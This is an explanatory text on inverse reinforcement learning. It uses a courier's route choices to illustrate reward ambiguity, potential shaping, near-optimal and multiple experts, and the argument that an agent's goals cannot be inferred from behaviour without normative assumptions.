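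Potential shaping is a less obvious change. Ng, Harada and Russell studied it in 1999, as a way of adding hints to a reward without changing the best policy. Choose any number Φ(s) for each situation s, called its potential, and set it to zero where the task ends. The shaped reward for moving from s to s′ by action a is

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose each of the courier's routes has two legs, and take γ = 1 because the trip is short. Let the potentials be 3 at the depot, 20 at the school, −7 on the ring road and 0 at the customer's door.

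| Leg | Original reward (minus minutes) | Change from shaping | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depot to school | −4 | 20 − 3 = 17 | 13 |
| School to customer | −6 | 0 − 20 = −20 | −26 |
| Short road, total | −10 | −3 | −13 |
| Depot to ring road | −5 | −7 − 3 = −10 | −15 |
| Ring road to customer | −9 | 0 + 7 = 7 | −2 |
| Ring road, total | −14 | −3 | −17 |

Both totals fall by 3, the potential of the depot, so the short road is still better by 4. The potentials in between cancel because each is added on arrival and subtracted on departure. The shaped reward leads to exactly the same driving as the wish to save time, although someone who read it leg by leg might conclude that the courier loves driving to the school and hates leaving it.

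The same cancellation happens over longer paths with discounting. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that single steps around a loop may earn a positive bonus, but no policy can raise its total by repeating the loop. It also restates the converse, that potential shaping is the only change to transition rewards, apart from a change of units, that preserves optimal policies whatever the transitions and the original reward.

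The last source of ambiguity is situations that the expert never visits. If the courier cannot reach them, as with a term-time morning in August, their rewards can be anything. If she could reach them but doesn't, their rewards can be almost anything, as long as they are not so high that she should have gone there.

### Why an expert who errs reveals more

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly which ambiguities remain for each type of expert. For rewards that depend only on the situation and the action, their results amount to splitting the reward into parts:

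r(s, a) = Ψ(s) − γ · E[Ψ(s′)] − loss(s, a)

Here Ψ(s) is the most that anyone can earn from s onwards, E[Ψ(s′)] is its average over the situations that action a may lead to, and loss(s, a) is how much worse a is than the best action. An optimal expert reveals which actions have zero loss. The other losses can be any positive numbers, and Ψ can be anything. Potential shaping changes Ψ but not the losses.

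A noisily rational expert also reveals how large the losses are, because she takes an action less often the more she would lose by it. If the learner knows that β is 0.55 per minute, a courier who takes the ring road one day in ten reveals a loss of 4 minutes. If she were perfectly optimal and never took the ring road, the learner could infer only that it isn't better, and it might be 4 minutes slower or 400.

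| What the learner wants to know | Exactly optimal expert | Noisily rational expert, β known |
|---|---|---|
| Which actions are best where she goes | known | known |
| How much worse the others are | only that they are worse | known |
| The potentials | unknown | unknown |
| Rewards in situations she could reach but avoids | nearly unrestricted | known, apart from the potentials |
| Rewards in situations she cannot reach | unknown | unknown |

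In the optimal column, we assume that the expert takes every optimal action at least sometimes. The fourth row differs because a noisily rational expert eventually tries every action.

Skalse and colleagues make the same point about people comparing pairs of runs. Error-free comparisons reveal only the order of the runs, whereas noisy ones also reveal how far apart they are. They caution that this depends on the precise form of the noise and on unlimited data. If β is unknown, the learner can infer only β times the loss, so the scale of the reward is again undetermined. Measuring large losses also requires a great deal of data. If the ring road were 20 minutes slower, the courier would, by the formula, take it one day in 59,050, or about once in 160 years. In practice, a noisily rational expert reveals the size of small losses and little more than a lower limit on large ones.

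In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) count how many numbers in the reward the expert's behaviour leaves undetermined. They use a close relative of the noisy-rationality formula, in which the expert also earns a bonus for acting unpredictably. With n situations and k actions, the reward consists of nk numbers. The policy supplies n(k − 1), because the probabilities in each situation must add up to 1, so n numbers remain free, one for each situation. With 20 situations and 5 actions, the policy supplies 80 numbers, but the learner needs 100. The missing 20 are the values of the situations, which the learner can set to anything. Cao and colleagues observe that many practical methods fill them in by implicitly treating the expert as short-sighted.

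Economists reached a similar result by studying choices about schooling, jobs and retirement. In *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, Magnac and Thesmar (2002) show that an analyst can recover people's utilities only after assuming the discount factor, the distribution of the random shocks to their preferences, and their present and future utility from one reference option. Any two sets of such assumptions can fit the same data equally well. Choices alone therefore cannot distinguish someone who plans ahead from someone with different tastes who cares only about today, a point they credit to Charles Manski. For example, the courier may take the first leg of the short road because of where it leads, or because she enjoys it.

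### When the ambiguity matters

If the learner only has to act in the same environment, most of this ambiguity is harmless. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the expert sometimes takes each optimal action, every reward that fits her behaviour has the same optimal policies. Their assumption excludes a constant reward, because a courier with no preference would sometimes use each road. Without this assumption, a learner might infer a constant reward and then drive anywhere. But in an unchanging environment the learner doesn't need a reward, because it can copy the expert.

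The courier's perfect holiday record fits the goal "save time", but it also fits "save time and avoid children", where driving past children is as bad as losing 20 minutes. This ambiguity becomes a problem when conditions change.

| Season | Reward | Short road | Ring road | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holidays | Save time | −10 | −14 | short road |
| Holidays | Save time, avoid children | −10 | −14 | short road |
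| Term | Save time | −10 | −14 | short road |
| Term | Save time, avoid children | −30 | −14 | ring road |

In September, a learner that acts on the first reward when the second is true scores −30 instead of −14, a loss of 16 every morning. A learner that makes the opposite mistake, taking the ring road when only time matters, loses 4. A cautious designer should therefore choose the ring road if the chance that the courier cares about children is above one in five. But both rewards predict the holiday records equally well, so the records don't change the designer's initial estimate of that chance.

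Noise would not help here. If the courier were noisily rational, her mistakes would reveal how much she minds the extra 4 minutes, but not how much weight she gives to children on the road, because there are none in August.

Economists know this problem from Robert Lucas's 1976 critique, which Cao and colleagues cite. Lucas argued that people change their decision rules when government policy changes, so a pattern fitted under the old policy may not predict behaviour under a new one. Predicting that behaviour requires knowing people's goals.

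Even a slight change can be enough. Suppose children cross the short road on one holiday morning in ten, and the courier can't tell in advance when they will. Her choice depends only on the road's average reward. A reward of −10 on every morning gives an average of −10, but so does a reward of 90 on clear mornings and −910 on mornings with children. If children then start to cross on 11% of mornings, the first average stays at −10, while the second falls to −20, which makes the ring road the better choice. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever the transitions change, a reward that fits the old behaviour perfectly can have any average under the new conditions. The theorem requires rewards that depend on the outcome of an action, and it puts no limit on their size. With a limit, a small change in the odds could have only a limited effect.

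Potential shaping can also lead the learner to choose the wrong route, depending on how it stores the reward. Suppose the depot's left exit leads to the school and its right exit to the ring road, and the learner has attached the shaped rewards from the earlier example to the exits, 13 for left and −15 for right. A new one-way system then swaps where the exits lead, but the first legs still take 4 minutes for left and 5 for right. Going left now takes 4 + 9 = 13 minutes, and going right takes 5 + 6 = 11. The learner adds the shaped rewards for the rest of each route, which are −2 from the ring road and −26 from the school. It gets 13 − 2 = 11 for left and −15 − 26 = −41 for right, so it goes left, which takes 2 minutes longer. If it had stored the potentials separately and recalculated the shaping for the new destinations, it would have gone right.

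### Watching the expert under other conditions

We could distinguish the courier's two possible goals by seeing which route she takes on one term-time morning. If she takes the ring road, she must consider driving past the children at least as bad as losing 4 minutes.

Amin and Singh show that a learner who can choose the environment freely can measure a perfect expert's preferences closely, even though each choice reveals only which of two options is better. Suppose the learner knows that the cost of driving past children is between 0 and 40 minutes, and that it can change the length of the ring road. It first makes the ring road 20 minutes slower than the short road. If the courier still takes the ring road in term time, the cost is at least 20 minutes, and if not, it is at most 20. Testing the midpoint of the remaining range each time halves that range, so ten settings narrow it to about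 0.04 minutes.

Amin and Singh's general method first finds the best and worst situations by offering the agent choices between pairs. It then has the agent choose between staying in some situation for certain and a gamble between the best and the worst, and adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent. For d situations and an accuracy of ε, the number of environments needed grows only as log(d/ε), because each environment can test many situations at once. The method recovers any reward that isn't constant, apart from its units. But it requires redesigning the environment at will, a degree of control that Amin and Singh call unrealistic.

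Cao and colleagues prove that a noisily rational expert's policies in two environments usually determine the reward up to an added constant, provided the environments share the same reward but have different discount factors or sufficiently different transitions. The expert's choices depend on both the immediate reward and the value of what comes later. Changing the discount factor or the transitions changes only the later value, so the learner can separate the two. With 20 situations and 5 actions, for example, the two policies give 100 equations for 40 unknown values.

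*Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains when this fails. If one set of potentials in the first environment and another set in the second can turn the true reward into the same false one, that false reward cannot be ruled out from behaviour in the two environments. When the environments are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated policies also cause large errors in the inferred reward. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the analysis to three experts, and also considers two experts who act in the same environment and differ only in how much they discount the future.

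A learner can also find out about the reward while it works. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) considers an assistant that does a series of tasks for one person. Each task has its own known reward, such as one for parallel parking successfully. To this the person adds a hidden reward that is the same in every task, such as one for being considerate to other drivers. The person demonstrates the right behaviour only when the assistant's loss exceeds ε.

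The assistant keeps a region of possible hidden rewards, in the shape of an ellipsoid, and acts on the one at its centre. Each demonstration rules out half of the region, and the assistant draws a new ellipsoid around the rest. If d numbers describe the hidden reward, the assistant makes at most

2d(d + 1) · log(4√d / ε)

mistakes, even if an adversary picks the tasks. For ten numbers and an ε of 0.1, that is about 1,065 mistakes. No method can do better in the worst case than a number proportional to d · log(1/ε). If the same task comes up every day, the assistant never identifies the hidden reward, but it doesn't need to, because one demonstration shows it what to do. It only has to learn the parts of the reward that affect the tasks it meets. The drawback is that it learns them by getting things wrong, and for the courier's learner one of those mistakes would be driving past the school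 in September.

### Choosing which conditions to watch

Demonstrations take effort to collect, and a designer usually has a limited choice of conditions. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for choosing among them. The method first goes through the available conditions in turn until it has a rough estimate of the reward. It then requests each new demonstration under the condition that would reveal the most about what is still uncertain. It measures this by calculating how strongly the expert's behaviour under each condition would respond to changes in the uncertain parts of the reward. Another August morning would score close to zero, because the courier's driving in August doesn't depend on how she feels about children.

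The guarantee concerns the learner's loss under the worst of the available conditions. After n rounds with m demonstrations each, and leaving out constants and logarithms, it is at most

D · K / (n · m)

where K is how many independent parts of the reward the conditions can reveal between them, and D is a similar number that also reflects how noisy the demonstrations are. The number of conditions affects only the length of the first phase. If the learner simply kept taking the conditions in turn, the corresponding bound would have their number in place of K, which is worse when many of them are redundant. The result assumes a noisily rational expert with a known β and a reward that is a weighted sum of known features. It also requires that the first phase use no more than half of the demonstrations, and that m not be too large.

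Villin and colleagues tested the method on sets of 100 random mazes with three goals of different worth. The version without a first phase did as well with 20 demonstrations as a learner that took the mazes in turn did with 100. The guarantee doesn't cover that version, and the version with a first phase took about 60 demonstrations to catch up with it. In some of the most useful mazes, walls blocked every goal. The simulated expert then wandered at random, which showed that all the squares it could reach were worth the same.

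In another experiment, the learners trained on ten sets of transition probabilities and were then tested on 1,000 new ones. The table gives the worst loss after 100 demonstrations, multiplied by 100. In the first column, the ten sets used for training were about equally different from one another, and in the second, some were much more unusual than others.

| Learner | Evenly varied conditions | Unevenly varied conditions |
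|---|---|---|
| Chooses conditions, no first phase | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Chooses conditions after a first phase | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Takes conditions in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Infers a reward from one condition | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Clones the expert in one condition | 15.05 | 20.01 |

Choosing conditions helped most when they varied unevenly and made no difference when they were all equivalent. The last two rows are evidence against the argument that a reward transfers better than a policy. When the learner had seen the expert under only one condition, the inferred reward did worse under new conditions than a plain copy of the expert's behaviour. It did better only when the learner had seen the expert under several conditions.

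All these experiments used simulated experts who followed the assumed formula exactly, so the learner always had the correct model of how goals turn into actions. Nobody has such a model for a real courier. For conditions outside the available set, the guarantee also has an extra term that no number of demonstrations can reduce, covering the parts of the reward that none of the available conditions reveal. For example, if the designer can vary the weather, the traffic and the length of the ring road, but only in August, when schools are closed, the demonstrations can't reveal the penalty for driving past children.

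## How much less do we learn when the expert is only near-optimal?

If the expert is only near-optimal, the feasible reward set grows, because it also includes rewards under which she makes mistakes. Suppose somebody declares that her suboptimality gap is at most U. The set then contains every reward r for which

V*(r) − VE(r) ≤ U

where V*(r) is the highest value any policy can reach under r, and VE(r) is the expert's value. Lazzati and colleagues note that setting U to zero gives the set for a perfect expert, and that every larger bound gives a set containing it.

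### Which road does the courier prefer?

The courier takes the ring road one day in ten. Let x be how much better the short road is, in minutes, counting everything she cares about. If x is positive, she loses x on a tenth of days, so her gap is 0.1x. If x is negative, the ring road is better and she loses |x| on the other nine-tenths of days, so her gap is 0.9|x|. If her gap is at most 0.4 minutes, the short road could be better by up to 0.4/0.1 = 4 minutes or worse by up to 0.4/0.9, about 0.44 minutes.

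| Declared bound (minutes) | Short road better by at most | Short road worse by at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.11 |
| 0.4 | 4 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 20 | 2.22 |

The bound does not even determine which road she prefers. More demonstrations would not help, because these ranges already assume that the learner knows her policy exactly. Knowing the exact gap would not be enough either. If the gap is 0.4, x could be either 4 or −0.44, and the better road is different for each value.

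When the expert is only near-optimal, ambiguity about the reward can hurt the learner even if conditions stay the same, whereas most of it was harmless in that case with a perfect expert. In an example from Lazzati and colleagues, a person eats a muffin when cake and soup are also available. One reward gives the muffin 0.99, the cake 1 and the soup 0, and another swaps the values of the cake and the soup. The muffin falls 0.01 short of the best option under both rewards, so both fit the person's choice equally well. But a learner that maximises the first reward when the second is true will choose cake and score 0, whereas copying the person would have scored 0.99.

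### Rare situations

The gap is an average, and it can hide large losses in situations that the expert seldom meets. Kim and colleagues prove a convenient form of a standard identity:

Δ = Σ d(s, a) · loss(s, a)

Here d is the expert's occupancy, and loss(s, a) is how much worse action a is than the best one in situation s. No term in the sum is negative, so no term can exceed Δ. If the expert visits a situation with frequency d, her average loss there can therefore be as large as

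Δ / d

With Δ = 0.01 and d = 0.001, the bound is 10. If each run has one decision and rewards lie between 0 and 1, no action can lose more than 1, so the bound doesn't rule out an expert that takes the worst possible action every time.

| How often the situation occurs | Largest average loss there, if Δ = 0.01 |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.02 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.1 |
| 1 in 50 | 0.5 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 (no limit) |
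| 1 in 1,000 | 1 (no limit) |

Suppose a child runs into the road one morning in a thousand, and the courier always brakes. If her average loss is bounded by 0.4 minutes per morning, she could still lose the equivalent of up to 400 minutes each time she brakes. The bound therefore doesn't show that braking was right, because it is also consistent with rewards under which she should have driven on.

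A smaller Δ would help, but to limit the average loss to 0.1 in a situation that occurs once in a thousand runs, Δ must be at most 0.0001. Suppose the expert answers questions and each answer is either right or wrong. To establish that limit on Δ with 95% confidence, an evaluator would need to see her answer about 30,000 randomly chosen questions without an error. If the evaluator instead tested her directly on the rare, serious questions, 29 answers without an error would be enough to show with the same confidence that her average loss on them is at most 0.1.

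Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli showed in *Offline Inverse RL* (2024) that a perfect expert's behavior leaves the best action undetermined only in situations she never reaches. If she is near-optimal rather than perfect, the best action is also undetermined in situations she rarely reaches.

A stricter bound would remove the problem. Poiani, Curti and colleagues, in *Sub-optimal Experts mitigate Ambiguity in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, require the expert to be within U of the best possible value from every situation, not just on average. An action she takes with probability p in some situation can then lose at most U/p, however rare the situation is. If the courier always brakes for the child, a bound of 0.4 from every situation means that braking loses at most 0.4 minutes. But we would then need to know that she acts nearly optimally even in emergencies, and her average performance is almost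 no evidence of that.

### Adding imperfect experts to a perfect one

Poiani and colleagues also assume that the learner observes a perfect expert and knows which expert that is. The imperfect experts' behavior then limits how bad the other actions can be. Suppose a perfect courier always takes the short road, which shows only that the ring road is no better. If a second courier always takes the ring road and loses at most 5 minutes, the short road must be 0 to 5 minutes faster. A second courier who drove exactly like the first would add no information.

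Poiani and colleagues prove that adding imperfect experts never reduces the amount of data the learner needs in the worst case, and can increase it if those experts take some actions only rarely. In a small forest-management simulation, the imperfect experts greatly reduced the largest possible loss for many actions. However, the simulation used bounds for the experts that were calculated from the true reward, which a real learner would not have.

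### Doing without the perfect expert

Kim and colleagues ask whether several imperfect experts can replace a perfect one. They form a feasible set for each expert, using that expert's declared bound, and keep only the rewards that belong to every set.

Adding an expert shrinks the set of possible rewards exactly when some reward still in the set would put her gap above her declared bound. Suppose we start with the courier's range, from −0.44 to 4, and add a second courier who uses the ring road eight days in ten. If the short road were better by 4 minutes, her gap would be 3.2, so any bound below 3.2 narrows the range. A bound of 1, for example, narrows it to between −0.44 and 1.25. But if the short road really is better by 4 minutes, any bound below 3.2 is false and excludes the true value. A courier who takes the ring road one day in a hundred would instead have a true gap of 0.04. A declared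 bound of 0.04 narrows the range to between −0.04 and 4, which still includes the true value.

Kim and colleagues also give a simpler sufficient condition for rewards that are never negative and add up to 1 over all pairs of situation and action. The set shrinks if the new expert's bound is below α/n, where n is the number of pairs that earlier experts have shown and α is the share of her time she spends on other pairs. If earlier experts have shown 100 pairs and she spends half her time on others, a bound below 0.005 is enough. All the earlier experts are optimal under a reward function that gives 1/n for each pair already shown and 0 for the rest. The new expert loses α/n under that function, which is more than her bound allows, so her demonstrations rule it out.

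Two theorems describe how close the remaining set comes to what a perfect expert would have revealed. Both measure the mismatch G, the largest gap a perfect expert would have under any reward still in the set, and both assume that no declared bound is too small.

The first theorem covers groups that come close to perfection:

G ≤ min [ ‖d − d*‖ + U ]

The minimum is over all mixtures of the experts, d is a mixture's occupancy, U is the same mixture of their bounds, and d* is the perfect expert's occupancy. The double bars mean the sum of the absolute differences. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a courier who takes the worse road one day in ten with a bound of 0.1 gives G ≤ 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. (Working out the range directly gives 0.11.)

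The second theorem requires no near-perfect expert. Choose a tolerance t. Suppose that for every false reward r̃, meaning one that gives the perfect expert a gap above t, there is a reward r′ that makes her optimal and an imperfect expert k such that

(r̃ − r′) · (d* − dk) > 0

Uk − t ≤ gap of k under r′ ≤ Uk

Then G ≤ t. The first condition means that switching from r′ to r̃ widens the perfect expert's lead over k. The second means that k's declared bound is nearly exact under r′. Under r̃, the perfect expert's own gap is more than t, and her lead over k is more than Uk − t. The sum of these is k's gap, which therefore exceeds Uk, so k's bound rules out r̃.

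These conditions are hard to meet. For example, suppose a false reward is given only for taking the ring road, which the perfect courier never takes. Under this reward she gets nothing and has no lead over anyone, so switching to it cannot widen her lead, and no group of experts can satisfy the first condition. The theorem then applies only if t is at least her gap under that reward, which is 1, and a mismatch of 1 guarantees nothing. The same problem arises for any action that the perfect expert avoids but could take often. The declared bounds may still exclude such a reward, but this theorem does not show that they do.

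Even exact bounds on how far experts fall short of optimal sometimes fail to rule out the reverse of the true reward. Suppose half of all deliveries are in the north of town and half in the south, and a wrong turn loses 1 point. One courier always turns correctly in the north and wrongly in the south, and another does the opposite. Each has a gap of 0.5 and a declared bound of 0.5. If every correct turn were wrong and every wrong turn correct, each courier would still have a gap of 0.5. The bounds limit how much of each courier's work is wrong, but don't show which part. A third courier who errs on a quarter of deliveries in both districts, with a bound of 0.25, would rule out this reversal, because her gap under it would be 0.75.

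### Fitting one reward to everybody

Other methods fit a single reward to all the demonstrations at once. Kim and colleagues prove that two of these methods can still be wrong by a constant amount even when the first theorem lets us make G as small as we like.

Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning treats the experts as noisily rational. Suppose a good courier takes the worse road one day in a hundred, and several bad couriers always take it. On a scale from 0 to 1, the good courier's bound of 0.01 is enough to keep G below 0.03, however many bad couriers there are. But the maximum-entropy method gives each courier a fixed β based on her declared bound, then finds the reward that makes everyone's choices most probable. If β is 5 for the good courier and 1 for the others, 13 bad couriers are enough to make the method favour the worse road by at least 0.5. This happens because the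 method assumes that anyone with a positive β takes better actions more often, so each bad courier counts as evidence that the worse road is better.

The other method is the ranking formula behind T-REX and D-REX. This counterexample has three actions, and the rankings place one perfect expert and two middling ones above a bad one. Two of the three comparisons favour the middling action, so the fitted reward puts all its weight on that action. The intersection avoids this mistake because the data includes the perfect expert with a declared bound of zero. The counterexample seems a little unfair because the rankings never compare the perfect expert with the middling ones. A single such comparison would make the fitted reward highest for the right action.

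### Choosing one reward from the set

To act on a reward, a learner must pick one from the set that fits the demonstrations, and that set always includes a constant reward. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) sorts existing methods into three groups: those that take any reward that fits, those that minimise the worst loss over the whole set, and those that minimise the average loss. The courier's range, from −0.44 to 4, shows how these groups differ.

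| Rule | What the learner does | Worst loss per day (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Any reward that fits | possibly the ring road every day | 4 |
| Smallest worst loss | the ring road one day in ten | 0.4 |
| Smallest average loss, with all values of x equally likely | the short road every day | 0.44 |

The most cautious rule copies the courier's behaviour exactly. Averaging lets the learner drop her trips on the ring road, but only because it treats all values of x as equally likely, and most of them are positive.

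Lazzati and Metelli show that a uniform distribution over rewards favours some policies before the learner has seen any data. Suppose one exit from the depot leads to a single street and the other to a choice of two. If we draw the reward of every street at random, the second exit is more often the best, because the better of its two streets usually beats the single street. Lazzati and Metelli instead construct a distribution that treats all policies equally, then average the rewards that fit the demonstrations. For a perfect expert with a fixed rule, the average is 1 for each action she takes and 0 for every other action in the situations she visits. A learner that maximises this average tries to repeat her actions even under new conditions, so it would still send the van past the school in September.

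Kim and colleagues instead add information by assuming that the experts are much better than some baseline policy, such as random behaviour or a language model before fine-tuning. They choose the reward that puts the experts furthest ahead of that baseline.

### How well the intersection works in experiments

Kim and colleagues tested this combination in a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that served as shortcuts. In one test, the first expert knew one portal, the second knew two, and so on up to all 20. In the other, each expert knew only one portal, and no two experts knew the same one. The table gives the perfect policy's gap under the inferred reward (lower is better), averaged over 20 random maps.

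| Experts | Method | 1 expert | 20 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasingly skilled | Intersection | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One portal each | Intersection | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The second test is more impressive because none of its experts was close to perfect. The baseline policy probably accounts for much of the result. Kim and colleagues attribute it to their second theorem, but the theorem's conditions fail here for any small tolerance, because the perfect policy avoids many actions that another policy could take often.

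They also trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, to score answers to arithmetic problems that required a chain of calls to five tools, such as addition and division. Each of five simulated experts could use one tool and wrote "unknown" in place of the others. The model scored a correct answer above one with a single wrong tool 63.7% of the time with one expert and 75.2% with all five, while the maximum-entropy method averaged 32.3%, worse than guessing. This shows that the approach can run on a language model, but the task was unusually favorable. Unlike human experts, the simulated ones labeled their mistakes, and the baseline answers, which consisted entirely of calls to "unknown", showed the learner what those mistakes looked like.

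### Who declares the bounds?

Some bounds follow from knowing how an expert differs from a perfect one, even if nobody knows the reward. Poiani and colleagues consider an expert who pursues the right reward but discounts the future by γ′ instead of γ. For rewards between 0 and 1, her gap is at most

2|γ − γ′| / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ′))

If γ is 0.9 and γ′ is 0.89, the bound is about 1.8 out of a possible 10. If γ′ is 0.8, the bound is 10, so it rules out nothing. Similar bounds hold for an expert who learned under different transitions and for one whose choices are close to a perfect expert's in every situation.

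When no such knowledge is available, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose bounds and tightening them while monitoring performance on validation data, though they acknowledge that better methods are needed. It is also unclear how a learner that doesn't know the reward would measure that performance.

A bound that is too large only wastes information, but one that is too small can exclude the true value. If potholes make the short road worse by 6 minutes, the courier's real gap is 5.4. A designer who declares a bound of 0.4 gets a range from −0.44 to 4, which excludes the true value of −6. The calculation would not reveal the mistake, because the feasible set is never empty, even when the bounds are badly wrong. It always contains the constant rewards, which give every expert a gap of zero.

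## Can the learner tell the expert's goals from the expert's mistakes?

A limit on the courier's suboptimality gap is an assumption about how well she pursues her goals. Without that assumption, we can't use her behaviour to rule out any goal, because whatever she does could be a large enough mistake in pursuing it.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, made this precise. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which is the procedure, biases included, that turns her reward function into a policy:

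π = p(R)

The learner sees only the policy π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the learner knows π perfectly, including what the expert would do in situations that never arise, and ask which planners and rewards could have produced π.

If the learner assumes nothing about how the expert turns a reward into a policy, any reward is compatible with the expert's policy. For any policy π and any reward R, the planner p that returns π whatever reward it receives satisfies p(R) = π.

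### Explanations that fit anybody

Suppose the courier takes the short road from Monday to Thursday and the ring road every Friday. She only wants to save time, but she believes a market closes the short road on Fridays. The market moved years ago, so she loses 4 minutes each week. Most people would call this a mistake, but other explanations predict the same driving.

| Planner | Reward | In words |
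|---|---|---|
| Plans well, but with a false belief about Fridays | minus minutes | She wants to save time and is mistaken |
| Plans perfectly | minus minutes, plus 5 for the ring road on Fridays | She enjoys the ring road on Fridays |
| Follows her routine whatever the reward | zero | She wants nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the road she takes that day, 0 for the other | She wants to do whatever she does |
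| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the road she takes that day, 0 for the other | She wants to avoid whatever she does, and always fails |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the last three degenerate, because anyone can construct them from the policy without learning anything about the person. The fifth is the fourth with both signs reversed. Reversing both signs in any explanation, including the one we believe, gives another that fits the same behavior. For example, the courier might want to waste as much time as possible but have a planner that reverses her wishes before acting on them.

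A learner that acts on the wrong explanation can do great harm. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) studied a related problem, in which the rewards an agent sees may be distorted in any way. It proved that every policy has some reward under which it loses at least half as much as the worst policy could lose under any reward. The proof pairs each reward with its reverse. Suppose the short road is 4 minutes faster and the learner takes it with probability q. It loses 4(1 − q) minutes on average if the courier wants to save time, and 4q if she wants to waste it. These losses add up to 4 for any q, so one of them is at least 2. Armstrong and Mindermann extend the result to unknown planners.

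The guarantees for copying still hold, because they don't depend on a planner. A perfect copy of the courier drives the ring road every Friday, as she does, and scores exactly what she scores under every reward in the table.

### Why watching her in more situations does not help

If the courier plans perfectly, an experimenter can measure how much she minds driving past children by changing the length of the ring road and noting when she switches roads. This assumes that she picks the road she prefers. A courier who has the opposite goals and always picks the road she likes less would switch at the same length, so no series of such experiments can separate the two explanations.

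Even telling her that the market has gone would not show for certain whether she had been mistaken. If she takes the short road the next Friday, most people would conclude that she had been, but she would also switch if she planned perfectly and preferred the ring road on Fridays until someone mentioned the market. Asking her what she wants has a similar problem. Her answer is one more action, and the learner can use it only by assuming that she is honest and knows what she wants.

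Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that looking at how a decision is made could help separate goals from mistakes. In their example, Alice calls a bet at poker. She may want Bob's money and think her hand is better, or she may want to flatter him by losing and think his hand is better. If her decision procedure estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is above one half, she seems to want the money. If it estimates that chance from Bob's confidence and calls when it is below one half, she seems to want to lose. This works only if the parts of the procedure are correctly labeled, and a brain has no such labels.

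### Preferring the simplest explanation

Armstrong and Mindermann's main claim is that preferring simpler explanations doesn't solve this problem. That preference is a natural response to contrived explanations, such as a taste that vanishes when someone mentions the market. They measure an explanation's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity K, the length of the shortest program that produces it.

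Any planner and reward that fit the courier can be turned into her policy by a short program, which applies the one to the other. Another short program turns her policy into any of the degenerate explanations. For example, the reward "1 for what she does, 0 for anything else" only needs a few lines around the program for her policy. If these steps add a and b bits, then

K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(policy) + b ≤ K(any pair that fits) + a + b

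So no explanation can be more than a + b bits shorter than a degenerate one. Reversing both signs of an explanation also adds very little complexity, so the true reward and its opposite are almost equally complex.

This part of the argument is close to a proof, but it depends on the programming language. Somebody could design a language in which the single character 0 stands for the explanation we consider right and every other explanation takes millions of characters. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring a "reasonable" one, in which operations like reversing a sign take little space, but nobody has a general definition of a reasonable language. In the reviews published by NIPS (2018), a machine-learning conference, one reviewer of the submitted draft objected that the added constants could be large. The number of possible programs grows exponentially with their length,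 so being within a large constant of the shortest does little to distinguish a program from the others. The reviewer still expected the central claim to hold.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation people would find reasonable is longer than the degenerate ones, so a preference for simplicity would favor the wrong answer. A reasonable explanation has to specify the size of every bias. In one experiment they cite, the amount people would pay for goods was affected by the last digits of their social security numbers, and an explanation would have to state by how much, for which goods and for which people. Judgements of rationality also differ between cultures, between people and even within one person, depending on how the question is worded. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that a reasonable explanation contains information that the policy lacks.

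Even if all this is right, the conclusion may not follow. Human policies are complicated, and the shortest way to describe one might be as a planner with a reward. The degenerate explanations would then be slightly longer than the reasonable one, because they would have to contain it. Armstrong and Mindermann argue against this by noting that nobody has found a simple way to infer goals from behaviour despite centuries of trying, but this is only weak evidence. They also admit that they can define a reasonable explanation only as one that agrees with human judgement, since an independent definition would nearly solve the problem.

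The argument about reversed signs is more troubling, and it doesn't need the conjecture. Even if simplicity ruled out every degenerate explanation, a learner would still have little reason to prefer the courier's goals to their exact opposite. Either could be a few bits simpler, depending on the language.

According to an appendix to the paper, preferring simple explanations still doesn't separate the expert's goals from its mistakes when simplicity counts running time as well as program length, although for two of the three degenerate explanations the argument then requires a planner that can read the reward's source code. In his introduction to Armstrong's blog post on the same result, *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, Rohin Shah notes that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity, but he considers it suggestive for the simplicity penalties used in machine learning.

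A commenter on that post objects that a few obvious facts would exclude the absurd cases. For example, someone who picks up a kitchen knife and makes a sandwich, when they could have stabbed themselves, presumably didn't want to be stabbed. Armstrong replies that any particular reward is easy to exclude, but that vast numbers of others remain, and that adding enough examples to exclude them all amounts to writing the right answer by hand. Neither shows how many examples it would take.

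### What the assumption of near-optimality was doing

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs what they call normative assumptions, which are about the planner or the reward and can't be learned from observation alone. People often agree about what someone wants and when that person is making a mistake, so they must already share some of these assumptions.

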